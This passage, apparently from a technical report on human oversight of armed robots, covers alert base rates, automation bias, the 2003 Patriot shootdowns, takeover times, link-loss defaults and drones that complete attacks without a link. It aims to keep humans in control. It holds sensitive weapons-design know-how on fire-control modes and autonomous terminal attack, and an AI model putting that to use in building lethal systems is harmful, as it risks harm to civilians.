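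Suppose the operator is 90 per cent accurate on both kinds of vehicle. She should decide whether to rely on the software by its chance of being right in the case in front of her, not by its average accuracy of 95 per cent. Among the 590 alerts, the software is right 16 per cent of the time and she would be right about 90 per cent of the time, so she should check every one. When it gives no alert, it is right 99.95 per cent of the time, and she would do harm by second-guessing it. If she compared only her 90 per cent with its 95, she might wrongly defer to it on the alerts too.

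Her check helps a great deal, but her agreement with the software that a vehicle is hostile is only a reason to keep watching it, and is far too little evidence to justify firing. If her mistakes are independent of the software's, she will agree with about 86 of the 95 correct alerts and about 50 of the 495 false ones, so more than a third of the vehicles they both call hostile will be harmless.

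The station should therefore not put "95 per cent" next to an alert. It should show how often alerts like this one have been right in similar conditions, preferably as a count, such as "About 1 in 6 alerts on this road has been a hostile vehicle". It should also give the date of the figure and the number of cases behind it. If soldiers have checked only 30 alerts and found 5 hostile vehicles, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 34 per cent. If nobody knows how many hostile vehicles use the road, the screen should show that this is unknown. An alert labelled "Vehicle to check" conveys a one-in-six chance more accurately than a red box marked "HOSTILE".

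### How reliable an aid has to be

Below some level of reliability, people do better without an aid. Wickens and Dixon estimated this level at about 70 per cent in a 2007 review of experiments. An aid can make people perform worse only because they keep using it or let it distract them when they could ignore it.

Designers should be careful about treating 70 per cent as a pass mark, because the evidence that a threshold exists is much stronger than the evidence for any particular number. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, repeated the analysis more rigorously for the US Federal Aviation Administration, using 12 studies. Their estimate was similar, at 65 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 39 to 72 per cent.

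The result also depends on what counts as a correct response. When Rein and colleagues evaluated a tool that warns air traffic controllers when two aircraft will come too close, it passed the 65 per cent mark only if they counted the pairs of aircraft about which it had rightly stayed silent. The difference is even larger for the recogniser on the road. With its 9,405 correct silences it scores 95 per cent, and without them it scores 95 out of 595, or 16 per cent. Software that never raised an alert would score 99 per cent if correct silences were counted. A buyer who hears that a recogniser is "95 per cent reliable" should ask for all four numbers in the middle of the table.

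The kind of error an aid makes also affects how people rely on it. As the previous section described, false alarms can make people stop believing the aid's alerts, while misses can make them stop trusting it when it gives no alert. Some experiments found these effects largely separate, but in a 2007 study by Dixon and others, false alarms also damaged people's trust in the aid when it gave no alert.

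The best alert threshold may also depend on the operator. Chen and Terrence found in 2009 that false alarms hurt performance more among participants who rated themselves good at controlling their attention, because they stopped using the aid. Misses hurt performance more among those who rated themselves poor at it, because they relied on the aid too much.

An alert can be correct even when it needs no response. If the software reports a man with a rifle and he turns out to be a village policeman, the detection was still correct. Lees and Lee found in 2007 that alerts that were correct but unnecessary in the circumstances increased people's trust and made them more likely to respond to later ones. This is a reason to state what the software detected ("long object, probably a rifle") separately from what it might mean. The operator can then see that the software detected the object correctly,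 and judge for herself whether the man is a threat.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Supervising Patriot, the air-defence system mentioned earlier as an example of veto control, resembles supervising an armed robot. Its computer detects and classifies aircraft and missiles, and in automatic mode it fires unless the crew objects. After Patriot units shot down the British Tornado and the American F/A-18 in 2003, several inquiries examined what the crews saw and what the army had taught them.

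The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait late on 22 March. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the RAF's inquiry, a symbol on the Patriot crew's radar display indicated an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming directly towards them. The descending Tornado met the software's criteria for such missiles, which were very broad because they covered the many types found worldwide, not just those Iraq was known to have.

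The Patriot crew did check, by sending the aircraft an electronic signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but they got no reply. The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's equipment had a fault, probably a power failure, and that the Tornado's crew had no warning of it. The Patriot battery also lacked the codes for a second, simpler signal that all coalition aircraft used, and it had no wider picture of the airspace because much of its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. Neither an enemy missile nor a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder would have replied, but the Patriot crew took the lack of a reply as confirmation of what the screen showed, fired, and killed both airmen.

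The inquiry found that Patriot crews learned to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", and that their training had not focused on identifying false alarms. It estimated that the crew had about a minute to decide, though other accounts give much less time, including the 15 seconds cited earlier. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the American investigation found the crew had followed existing procedures and had not been negligent. This is compatible with the inquiry's findings, since the crew did what the army had trained them to do.

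*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), by a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, reports that a series of operational tests had already shown Patriot's software misclassifying what it tracked. The crews' training left this out, and an army board criticised the training for teaching "rote drills" instead of high-level judgement. Crews can hardly judge when to rely on the system if nobody tells them when it fails.

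In the second case, on 2 April, two Patriot batteries and a command centre all reported an incoming missile that did not exist. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) quotes the official summary, which says the matching reports made operators "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile". Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference with the radar. Three reports are stronger evidence than one only if their errors are independent, and here they were not. The operator on the road would face the same problem if Robots 3 and 4 both labelled a truck "hostile", because they run the same software. The station should show the two labels as a single classification based on two cameras.

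The accounts disagree about how the missiles came to be fired. According to the official summary, the command centre ordered the launch. By Hawley's account, commanders had put the launchers on standby after the first incident so they could take a second look, and the officer in charge said only, "Bring your launchers to ready". The battery was still in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as a launcher was ready. The missile's own seeker then found the F/A-18, and the missile killed the pilot. In both accounts people trusted the system too readily, but in Hawley's they also misunderstood what it would do next, which better judgement about when to trust it would not have corrected.

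The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, provides a real base rate. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties during the 30 days of the campaign, and Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles, a ratio of friends to enemies of more than 4,000 to 1. Two of the American units' 11 engagements, or 18 per cent, hit friendly aircraft, even though crews shot at a friendly aircraft only about once in 20,000 sorties. The board noted that a largely automatic procedure and crews trained to trust the software would suit a heavy missile attack but did not suit a sky full of friendly aircraft.

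The first response erred towards under-reliance. After the second shootdown, the US Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, unless it authorised each shot. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that, so in Hawley's view the decision effectively removed Patriot from combat. No more missiles came, so the restriction was never tested in an attack.

Slower changes followed. The Defense Science Board called for more operator control, which would require new software, displays and training. The army added another layer of oversight to decisions to fire, put incidents like those of 2003 into its training, and taught crews to question the software's classifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that training had not become much longer, that crews still moved on before they were proficient, and that similar errors still occurred in tests when events did not follow the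 script. He also doubted whether anyone can supervise such a system reliably through long hours when nothing happens.

### Experiments since 2022

Most of the experiments described so far are more than 15 years old, and few tested soldiers. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a much larger experiment, run in 2022 with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice from a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer.

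In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, people with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Automation bias appeared among those who knew a little, and levelled off among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how well they understand a subject. The survey compared different people at a single time, so it doesn't prove that a short course would make anyone more prone to automation bias. The pattern is still a reason to check what operators do after a half-day introduction to the software, when they may have gained more confidence than knowledge.

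In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared the results with those of 702 members of the public from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had also attended university. On the easier pictures, cadets changed their answer to follow wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of all trials with AI advice, right or wrong, against 9.0 per cent for the comparison group. For trials where the advice was wrong, the rates were about 8 per cent and 18 per cent, according to the researchers' statistical model.

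The paper also reports that the cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and the public in 45.1 per cent. These rates probably overstate how much both groups under-relied on the AI. The cadets' total of 516 trials is about the same as the number of all the easier trials with AI advice, so the count seems to include people whose first answer was already right and who had no reason to change it. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that the measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

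The result on over-reliance is more solid, though its cause is uncertain. The cadets knew more about AI, but they were also better at the task. In practice rounds they identified 77 per cent of aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52 per cent, hardly better than guessing. The gap in over-reliance remained after the model adjusted for this difference. The cadets were also volunteers, and took the test three years later than the public did. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that their training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". The experiment also did not measure errors of omission, such as overlooking an aircraft because no alert had sounded.

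### Comparing four remedies

Asking operators how much they trust the robot is a poor way to judge any remedy for relying on it too much or too little. In *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems* (Chiou, McCabe and colleagues, 2021), 20 people drove a simulated rescue robot on the same course five times. Their stated trust tended to rise with practice, although the robot was no more reliable on the last run than on the first. In *Effects of Shared Control on Cognitive Load and Trust* (Pan, Eden and colleagues, 2024), 24 people guided a robot arm, and their stated trust changed with how much of the movement the robot controlled. Neither result shows whether people relied on the robot at the right moments. To find that out, a designer has to count how often operators accept wrong advice and how often they reject right advice.

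Displaying the software's confidence is the easiest remedy, since the software usually calculates a confidence figure already. The cadets paid attention to this kind of information, changing their answers in 8.5 per cent of trials when the adviser had supposedly been tested extensively and in 4.6 per cent when it was supposedly still in testing. The public hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues interpret the cadets' response as calibrated trust. But the experimenters had decided at random whether each piece of advice would be right, so the description was no guide to its accuracy, and a wrong confidence figure will likewise mislead the operators who read it most carefully.

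Operators can learn from feedback on past errors how accurate they and the software are. Beck and others found that performance feedback, combined with training in realistic scenarios, reduced both misjudgement of the aid and refusal to use an aid known to be better. In the field, a patrol can search a truck after a false alert and report back, but usually nobody finds out when the software passes a hostile truck as harmless. Random checks would rarely find these misses, since only one case without an alert in about 1,900 was a miss in the earlier example. The army would learn more by putting dummy weapons in its own vehicles, driving them past the robots with the guns on safe, and counting how many the software missed.

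Requiring the operator to commit to a judgement before she sees the software's label keeps the label from influencing that judgement, but Dzindolet's experiments suggest that it also makes her less willing to change her mind. That is acceptable if she thinks a man is a farmer and the software labels him a fighter. It could be fatal if she thinks he is a fighter and the software labels him a farmer, a case that resembles the Vincennes. The station can deal with both cases by treating any disagreement between her and the software as a reason to hold fire. Everyone in the aircraft experiments of 2022 and 2025 committed to a judgement first, so those results don't show how much the step helped.

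Training with failures matters most for rare errors, which operators may otherwise meet for the first time in combat. The Defense Science Board wanted Patriot crews to practise on confusing scenarios with surprises. The scenarios should include the software's known mistakes and explain their causes. They should also include cases in which the software looks wrong but is right, because a course consisting only of failures would teach operators to ignore it. Hawley's later observations suggest that adding a few such cases to an old course is not enough.

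These remedies can be combined for requests to fire. When Robot 4's software picks out a vehicle, the station could first show only "Vehicle to check" and the picture. The operator marks the vehicle "hostile", "not hostile" or "can't tell". The station then shows the software's label, the evidence for it, and how often such labels have been right on this road. If the two judgements differ, the gun stays on safe until she or her commander resolves the difference. Recording her own view first might add 5 seconds, and she had 41 seconds to spare in the earlier example at dusk. This step would waste time on the hundreds of vehicles that raise no question of force.

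## Switching between autonomy and direct control

An operator who distrusts what a robot is doing can pick up the joystick and drive it herself. Robots in the field commonly mix autonomy and direct control. The Predator could fly itself while its crew aimed the camera by hand, and some Ukrainian drones fly under manual control until they near the target and then guide themselves.

Control can switch when the operator takes over, when the robot signals that it needs help, or when the radio link fails and leaves the robot to act alone. An operator who takes over chooses the moment, but a robot's signal may come while she is busy with another robot. If the link fails, she cannot control the robot until the link is restored, so someone must decide beforehand what the robot will do.

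### Taking over after a long time watching

Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation*, used a navigation task to demonstrate the out-of-the-loop problem, in which monitoring erodes awareness and skill. An expert system, a program built on stored rules, helped people carry out the task. When it failed, people with poor situation awareness took longer to decide what to do. Endsley and Kiris attribute the problem to a shift from active to passive processing, since people learn less about a route by watching a machine choose it than by choosing it themselves. The loss of awareness also depended on how much control people had kept while the system was working.

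In 2014 Onnasch and others combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They ranked the conditions in each experiment by how much the machine did, and scored how closely the results followed that ranking. A score of +1 means the outcome always rose with automation, and −1 means it always fell.

| Outcome | Average correlation with more automation | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
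| Performance while the automation works | +0.51 | 16 |
| Performance after the automation fails | −0.34 | 9 |
| Workload that people reported | −0.24 | 12 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 | 11 |

Automation therefore helped during normal operation but hurt when it failed. Onnasch and others call this the lumberjack effect, because the taller the tree, the farther it falls. The results vary a good deal between experiments, though. Endsley and Kiris's experiment contributes −0.84 to the second row, while Endsley and Kaber's later *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) contributes almost exactly zero.

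The effect looked much worse in experiments where automation chose actions rather than only analysing information. Across six of these, the correlation with performance after a failure was −0.90. This number deserves less weight than it usually gets, because only two of the six appear to have tested what happened after a failure, and both came from members of Onnasch's own team. All but four of the 18 experiments used students as participants. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study automation in complex workplaces, doubt that such data can predict how people will perform in a reasonably complex system. Designers can reasonably rely on the direction of the effect, but not on its size.

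Operators are often poorly prepared to take over when a robot needs help, which weakens the common safety argument that an autonomous robot is acceptable because a person can always intervene. If a robot gets out of easy ditches by itself, its operator handles only the hard ones, and must do so after looking elsewhere. Better software makes this worse because operators practise less and each request for help surprises them more. Endsley calls this problem the "automation conundrum" in *Situation awareness and the future of automation*. Taking over also requires a good link, and the dust or jamming that stops the robot from driving itself may ruin the video as well.

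Teleoperation is still worth keeping as a fallback, but the operator has to stay able to use it well. She could drive one robot by hand for ten minutes in each quiet shift, and choose each robot's next observation post herself instead of accepting the software's choice. Both would make her somewhat less efficient on ordinary days.

### The takeover budget

At 20 km/h, Robot 2 covers 5.56 metres a second. If the operator needs 8 seconds to understand the scene, the robot has to warn her at least

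8 × 5.56 = 44 metres

before the trouble. Half a second of latency adds about 3 metres, and braking adds more. These figures are illustrative, and the one that matters most is the 8 seconds.

Most of the evidence on takeover time comes from cars that drive themselves until they meet something they cannot handle. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles. In one collection of 520 cases, drivers took an average of 2.72 seconds to take over, but the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In records of 1,143 takeovers from four vehicle manufacturers, the average was only 1.14 seconds.

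Those times end at the driver's first deliberate input, such as turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees. A driver can do that without knowing what is behind the car. UDV's *Automated driving, Requirements for drivers*, from the German insurers' accident researchers, gives separate times for taking control and for understanding the situation. In a simulator experiment with 60 people, 90 per cent of heavily distracted drivers had switched the automation off within 7 to 8 seconds. But they took 12 to 15 seconds to glance at the mirror and the speedometer, which the researchers treated as signs of that understanding.

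Average takeover times also don't show how long the slowest people take. Claims Journal (2017) describes an experiment by Eriksson and Stanton in which 26 people drove a simulator at 70 mph. When there was no emergency, they needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over, and longer when they had been busy with another task. The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) concludes that designers should plan for the range of times, not only the average. The table applies these times to Robot 2.

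| Takeover time | What it measures | Distance at 20 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 seconds | Average time to the first deliberate input (Liang and colleagues) | 15 metres |
| 8 seconds | Nine in ten distracted drivers have switched the automation off (UDV) | 44 metres |
| 15 seconds | Nine in ten have checked the mirror and speedometer (UDV) | 83 metres |
| 25.7 seconds | The slowest unhurried takeover (Claims Journal) | 143 metres |

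This evidence suggests that 8 seconds is closer to the time an operator needs to take the controls than to the time she needs to understand the situation. The drivers were also sitting in the vehicle, and Mutzenich's (2022) doctoral thesis, *Situation Awareness of Remote Vehicle Operators*, argues that a remote operator will inevitably know less than someone on board. In one of its experiments, people who also had a rear-view picture understood the scene worse than those without one. In another, people responded faster and more accurately to all-round video in a headset than on a screen.

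Robot 2 may be unable to give 44 metres of warning. If its low camera can't make out a ditch until the robot is 10 metres away, an operator who needs 8 seconds can take over in time only if the robot drives no faster than 1.25 metres a second, a slow walk. An earlier warning would rest on weaker evidence and could make the takeover worse. Liang and colleagues found that drivers take over better with some time to spare, but worse when the warning comes much too early, partly because they may take it for a false alarm. They propose that the car should predict how long the driver will need in each situation and add a buffer.

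A ground robot can simply stop. Braking at 3 metres per second squared, Robot 2 stops in about 5 metres, and the operator can then take 25 seconds without hitting anything. Experts interviewed for *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) described a similar procedure, in which the vehicle notifies the remote operator while it brings itself to a safe state, usually a standstill. The operator connects, assesses the situation, and only then takes over. She can either drive the vehicle or just assist it, for instance by marking a path around the obstacle. Assistance suits an out-of-the-loop operator better, because the robot still handles the steering.

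Stopping removes the deadline only if it is safe to stop. A fixed-wing drone cannot stop in midair, and a ground robot that halts in front of a gunman is easier to hit.

### When the robot asks for help

An operator with four robots cannot watch all of them for signs of trouble, so it seems sensible to have the robots alert her when they need help. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, examined the alternative, in which the operator decides when to step in. Their 27 participants watched a simulated tracked robot explore four tunnels. Participants could intervene once in each tunnel by placing a waypoint, and the researchers then ran the simulation forward to see how much ground the robot covered.

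The 11 novices stepped in earlier than the others, and their interventions did not significantly increase the area the robot covered. Interventions by the 11 intermediate and five experienced participants did increase it. In one tunnel, where the robot's only serious mistake came late in the mission, the robot did better alone than with any of the three groups. Novices were the most confident, at 7.0 out of 10, compared with 6.8 for the experienced group and 4.2 for the intermediate group, although only 19 people answered that question. The statistical tests seem to treat each person's four interventions as coming from four different people, which makes the differences between groups look more certain than they are.

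Most participants, especially novices, preferred the robot to ask for help. Experienced participants were more willing to step in unasked, and their interventions show why the station needs to support both requests from the robot and unprompted intervention. In the tunnel where the robot did best alone, its mistake was to re-explore a long passage instead of entering a short new one. A robot can ask for help only with problems it can detect, and a fault detector would have missed this one because the robot was not stuck.

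The request should also specify what kind of help the robot needs. *MoRoCo* (2025), a scheme for robot teams with poor communications, distinguishes requests to confirm data from requests for direct assistance at a given place and for a given time. On the road, the operator might answer "Is this track passable?" in 5 seconds, but if the request is "Drive me out of this ditch, about 2 minutes", she knows that the other three robots will have to manage without her while she does it.

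### Two calls at once

Suppose, again with illustrative figures, that Robots 2 and 4 request help at the same moment while driving at 20 km/h. The operator turns to Robot 2 and takes 8 seconds to understand the scene and 12 to steer past the obstacle. She then needs another 8 seconds to understand Robot 4's scene, so she is ready to steer it 28 seconds after its request. By then Robot 4 has travelled 156 metres. A warning distance of 44 metres, enough for one robot, is far too short for the second.

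Overlapping calls need not be rare, even if they are unrelated and the operator is free most of the time. If each of the four robots calls once every 10 minutes on average, she receives 24 calls an hour and spends 8 minutes on them. When one robot calls, there is about a one-in-ten chance that she is already helping one of the other three, so calls will overlap two or three times an hour.

*Reverse to Advance* (2026), a paper on training robot arms, similarly estimates from measurements of a single robot that ten robots would occupy one operator for 8.5 to 30.8 per cent of the time, depending on the task. The paper notes that these averages do not limit how many alerts can occur at once, and proposes a queue in which a robot that needs help pauses while the others continue.

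On the road, every robot should likewise be able to wait safely through the longest queue the designer expects. The station should order the queue by what would happen if no operator responded, not by which robot requested help first. If Robot 2 has stopped in an empty field and Robot 4 is rolling towards a farmyard, the operator should attend to Robot 4 first. All the guns should stay on approval control throughout.

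### What a robot does when the link fails

Once the link has gone, the operator's oversight consists of whatever she or her commander decided earlier. The designer can choose among several defaults.

| The robot | What oversight remains | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stops and makes its gun safe | It starts nothing new that nobody has approved | It blocks the road, or someone captures it |
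| Returns to where it last had a signal | The operator will probably regain control, and can approve the route in advance | It drives past people whom nobody is watching |
| Continues its task, including firing | Only the limits and targets set before the link failed | Nobody can stop it when the situation changes |
| Continues, but holds fire | A person still makes every decision to fire | It can hit a pedestrian, and it cannot defend a patrol |
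| Deactivates itself | The mission ends within limits set beforehand | The army loses the robot, and an explosive charge could hurt bystanders |

Holding fire is the only default that lets a robot keep working while leaving the decision to fire, which policy most clearly reserves for a person, in human hands. It also fits the American directive's rule for weapons that cannot stay within their limits. But a heavy vehicle driving itself is still dangerous, so Robot 4 might hold fire and also stop if it is near the village or return if it is in open country.

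An enemy can learn these rules. If jamming always sends the robots home, the enemy can clear them from the road whenever it likes. Letting the guns fire during jamming would remove that weakness, but nobody could call off the shots. A better solution is to guard the road another way, such as with soldiers, when the robots leave.

The designer also has to define when a link has failed, because links often drop out briefly. A robot that waits 30 seconds before reacting may keep acting on permissions that the operator is trying to withdraw, but one that turns for home after every one-second dropout may never finish a patrol. The gun and the wheels can have separate timers, so Robot 4 could make its gun safe after 1 second without contact, stop moving after 5 seconds, and start back after 2 minutes. The map should show what each robot will do if its link drops, because the operator can't change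 that after the link is lost.

When robots are certain to lose contact during a mission, the operator can limit how long each loss lasts. In *MoRoCo*, the operator sets a maximum age for the map information she receives, and the robots must plan their movements so that new information arrives in time. On the road, she might allow Robot 3 to search a gully without a signal for 4 minutes before it must come back into range and report. Her picture of the gully would then never be much more than 4 minutes old, but a person's situation there could change greatly in that time.

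### Drones that finish the attack alone

In Ukraine, jamming has pushed both armies towards fibre-optic cables and software that can fly the last stretch of an attack without a link to the operator. The War Zone's *Automated terminal attack capability* suggests that in early versions of this software, an autopilot may have held the drone's course after the link broke. Such a drone hits whatever is at the end of its path, while a drone that locks on to an image of the target follows it as it moves.

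*Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Pavlov and Hunder, Reuters, November 2025) describes the second kind. The drone locks on to the image of a target in its camera and can keep flying towards it after the pilot loses contact. A pilot with the call sign Mex said that a strike 20 kilometres away, on what appeared to be a Russian tank, would have been impossible without this system. Ukraine had introduced dozens of such systems, some of them on thousands of drones, and said that a human must make any decision to strike.

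How much the pilot decides depends on what they mark. If the pilot locks on to a tank that fills the screen, a person has selected that tank. But Mex said he could also set a point 2 to 3 kilometres away from a car and the system would adjust to it, because it has learned to recognise cars and motorcycles. At that distance the pilot may see little more than a dot. If two cars are near the point, the software may in effect choose between them, and the report does not explain how.

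Long-range drones may leave more of the targeting to software. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026) cites Ukraine's defence ministry as saying that operators fly these drones to a designated target grid, where onboard systems take over navigation and targeting. A person has chosen the grid, but the ministry's account leaves unclear what planners load into the drone, and so whether a person has also chosen the object to strike. A refinery will still be where the planners expected it, whereas a truck may have left and another may have parked in its place. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* finds that such systems typically do not find, select and engage targets entirely by themselves.

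The pilot can call off the attack only while the link lasts, and only if the designer has kept a control for it. On the Ukrainian LITAVR, which hunts other drones, the pilot confirms a target at up to about 2 kilometres and presses a button marked "Intercept". The drone then steers itself, but the pilot can still control its thrust or detonate it remotely. Pavlov and Hunder mention no way to stop a drone that has lost contact, and no radio command could reach one. The pilot's decision therefore becomes final when jamming cuts the link, and the enemy chooses when that happens.

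If a drone loses its link 2 kilometres from its target and flies on at 100 km/h, it will arrive 72 seconds later. A person walking at 1.4 metres a second can cover 100 metres in that time, so a truck that was isolated when the pilot approved the attack may have a family beside it on impact. The software could break off if it loses its lock or if the truck enters a no-fire zone. These rules are worth having, but neither accounts for people approaching the truck.

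The lock can also fail. The Institute for the Study of War (2025), an American think tank, reports that Russia's Lancet-3 drones had glitches in their lock-on mode in late 2023 and early 2024. Footage from January 2024 showed one drone locking on to an armoured vehicle and then swerving away at the last moment. Nobody had approved whatever lay in its new path, although a human had presumably approved the vehicle.

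With this technique, a human still chooses the target, sometimes with good information, but can't reverse the decision. That may be defensible against a tank in a field with no civilians for kilometres. On the road near the village, where it is hard to tell farmers from fighters, the operator often learns what she needs to know in the last minute.

### Who may change the mode

While the link works, either the operator or the software has to determine when to switch between steering and supervising. Hussein and Abbass distinguish three arrangements: in adaptable control the operator determines the timing, in adaptive control the software does, and in mixed-initiative control either can.

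Letting the operator decide when to switch keeps her in charge but gives her another task. *Intelligent Mode-switching Framework for Teleoperation* (Kizilkaya, She and colleagues, 2024) argues that this adds to her mental demands, and proposes software that infers her intentions and learns when to switch. Operators can also switch at the wrong times. Chiou and colleagues describe an earlier study in which operators were slower to return to autonomy after it had become reliable again than they had been to abandon it.

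Chiou and colleagues' own experiment, with the simulated rescue robot, compared operator-only switching with shared switching, with ten people in each group. Participants could drive with a joypad or click on a destination and let the robot navigate there itself. In the shared version, the software also switched modes if the robot was doing badly compared with the motion predicted by a route planner. Every run included 30 seconds in which participants had to solve visual puzzles, which hampered their driving, and another 30 seconds in which artificial noise in the laser scanner hampered the robot's autonomous driving.

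The two groups did not differ significantly in their trust in the robot, their confidence in themselves or their sense of mutual understanding. All three ratings rose significantly between the first and fifth runs with shared switching but not with operator-only switching. This is limited support for shared switching, because a significant change in one small group and not in the other does not establish that the groups differ. Within the shared group, people who felt they understood the robot better switched modes less often themselves and finished sooner. Every mode change triggered a spoken announcement, an on-screen message and an alarm like the one for autopilot disconnection in aircraft, so the study did not test silent switching.

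According to Hussein and Abbass, the main drawback of adaptive control is that the machine holds the authority to delegate. For example, Robot 4's software could classify the operator as overloaded and take back the steering just as she is pulling the robot away from a farmyard. The software would not register this as an error.

Software that switches according to workload will also make this mistake often, for the same reason that most of the alerts about hostile vehicles were false. If the operator is overloaded 5 per cent of the time, and the software's estimate of her workload is right 90 per cent of the time whether she is overloaded or not, about two-thirds of its interventions would come when she was coping.

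Letting both the operator and the software switch modes is reasonable for driving if the software's role is limited. The software can offer to take over, but should do so unasked only if the operator has let go of the joystick or the robot is about to hit something. The operator should be able to refuse or reverse the change with one press. For the guns, the software should be free to reduce its own authority by switching them from ready to safe. It should never increase its authority by switching from approval control, where the operator must approve firing, to veto control, where the software fires unless the operator stops it.

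## Testing whether the oversight works

A control station can follow every recommendation so far and still fail when tired soldiers use it over a bad radio link. The most direct way to test it is to have soldiers use it under those conditions, make the robots go wrong on purpose, and count how often the soldiers stop the mistake in time.

### Setting up the test

The test operators should resemble the soldiers who will work at the station and should have the same training. Some should have only just passed the course. Developers, like the two swarm commanders at Fort Campbell, make poor test subjects because they know where the software fails and what every symbol means.

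Test scenarios should be as uneventful as the job. In a half-hour demonstration with an incident every few minutes, an operator expects trouble and looks for it. On the road, she may watch farmers go by for five hours before an incident. Testers should therefore run full six-hour shifts, some at night, and put some errors in the last hour. They should also add latency, drop the link occasionally, and have a commander call her on a noisy radio while she is checking a request.

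Then the testers plant errors in the robots' behaviour. The guns carry no ammunition, but the screen shows them as ready. The table lists three example errors and what would count as success.

| Planted error | She notices | She understands | She stops it in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot 4 labels a spade "rifle" and requests approval to fire | She questions the label | She can say that the object is a spade, or that the picture is too poor to tell | She rejects the request, or withdraws her approval before the gun would have fired |
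| Robot 3 turns its camera from the footpath to follow a dog | She opens the change on her list | She can say that nobody is watching the path | She turns the camera back within 2 minutes |
| Robot 2's video freezes while the robot drives on | She reports a frozen picture | She can say that she doesn't know what is ahead | Robot 2 stops before it reaches a ditch |

Designers can use separate scores to decide what to repair. If operators don't notice the frozen picture, the station needs a better alert, but if they notice it and can't find the stop control, it needs a different layout. The first row is harder to score under approval control, because a request that expires while the operator is busy prevents the shot just as a deliberate rejection would. Testers have to ask the operator afterwards which one happened, or they will count a missed request as good judgement.

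As in training, some of the requests should look wrong but be right. Otherwise, an operator who rejects everything will get a perfect score.

The planted errors also have to be rare, because people miss more of what they seldom see. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and others, people searched cluttered pictures for tools. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only one picture in 100 did. At the earlier rate of two requests a minute, a six-hour shift with five planted errors would have about 720 requests. Planting 60 errors would finish the test sooner, but it would overstate how well the operators catch errors.

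### What each measure misses

The usual test of situation awareness is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley developed in the 1980s. Testers freeze the simulation at a moment the operator can't predict, blank her screens, and ask questions that cover all three levels of awareness. They might ask where Robot 3 is, why it stopped, and which robot will need her attention next. They then compare her answers with the simulator's record.

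SAGAT freezes the task and blanks the screen while the operator answers questions, which can reveal that she performs well only by luck. But it partly tests memory, so she may fail a question about battery levels that she could have answered at a glance with the screen on. A related method leaves the screen on and times her answers. This credits her for knowing where to look, but a question about Robot 3 also prompts her to look at it. With either method, testers should not ask about a planted error until her chance to catch it has passed. SAGAT works best in a simulator because testers cannot freeze a real robot on a road.

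Testers often measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index. After a task, the operator rates its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, as well as her own performance, effort and frustration. The ratings are easy to collect and can show that one screen is more tiring than another. But an operator who never noticed that Robot 3 had turned away did no work on the problem, so she may truthfully report a low workload. A low rating is therefore a good sign only if she also caught the errors.

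Eye tracking records where an operator looks and for how long. If she approves a shot without looking at the wide view, she can't have used it to check the surroundings. But looking at the view doesn't prove that she noticed what it showed. In 2013 Drew, Võ and Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for nodules, and put a picture of a gorilla in the last scan. Twenty of them didn't report it, and 12 of those 20 had looked straight at it.

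Average time to intervene can be badly misleading, even though time seems a more objective measure, because the average leaves out operators who never intervene. Suppose ten operators use one station, and six stop the robot after 8 seconds while four never stop it. The average recorded time is 8 seconds. On a second station, six of ten operators stop it after 8 seconds and four after 30, for an average of 16.8 seconds. The first station looks twice as fast, but it is clearly worse because four operators never stopped the robot. Testers should report the share of operators who stopped the robot before the deadline, and start the clock when the evidence reaches the screen, not when the operator first reacts.

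### Reading a low override rate

Armies will find it easiest to count how often operators overrule the robot, since the station can record this on every shift. The count reveals little by itself. Take two stations, again with invented figures, whose software each makes 1,000 proposals:

| | Station A | Station B |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals that are wrong | 10 | 100 |
| Wrong proposals the operator overrides | 10 | 10 |
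| Override rate | 1% | 1% |
| Wrong proposals that go ahead | 0 | 90 |
| Planted errors caught, out of 60 | 60 | 6 |

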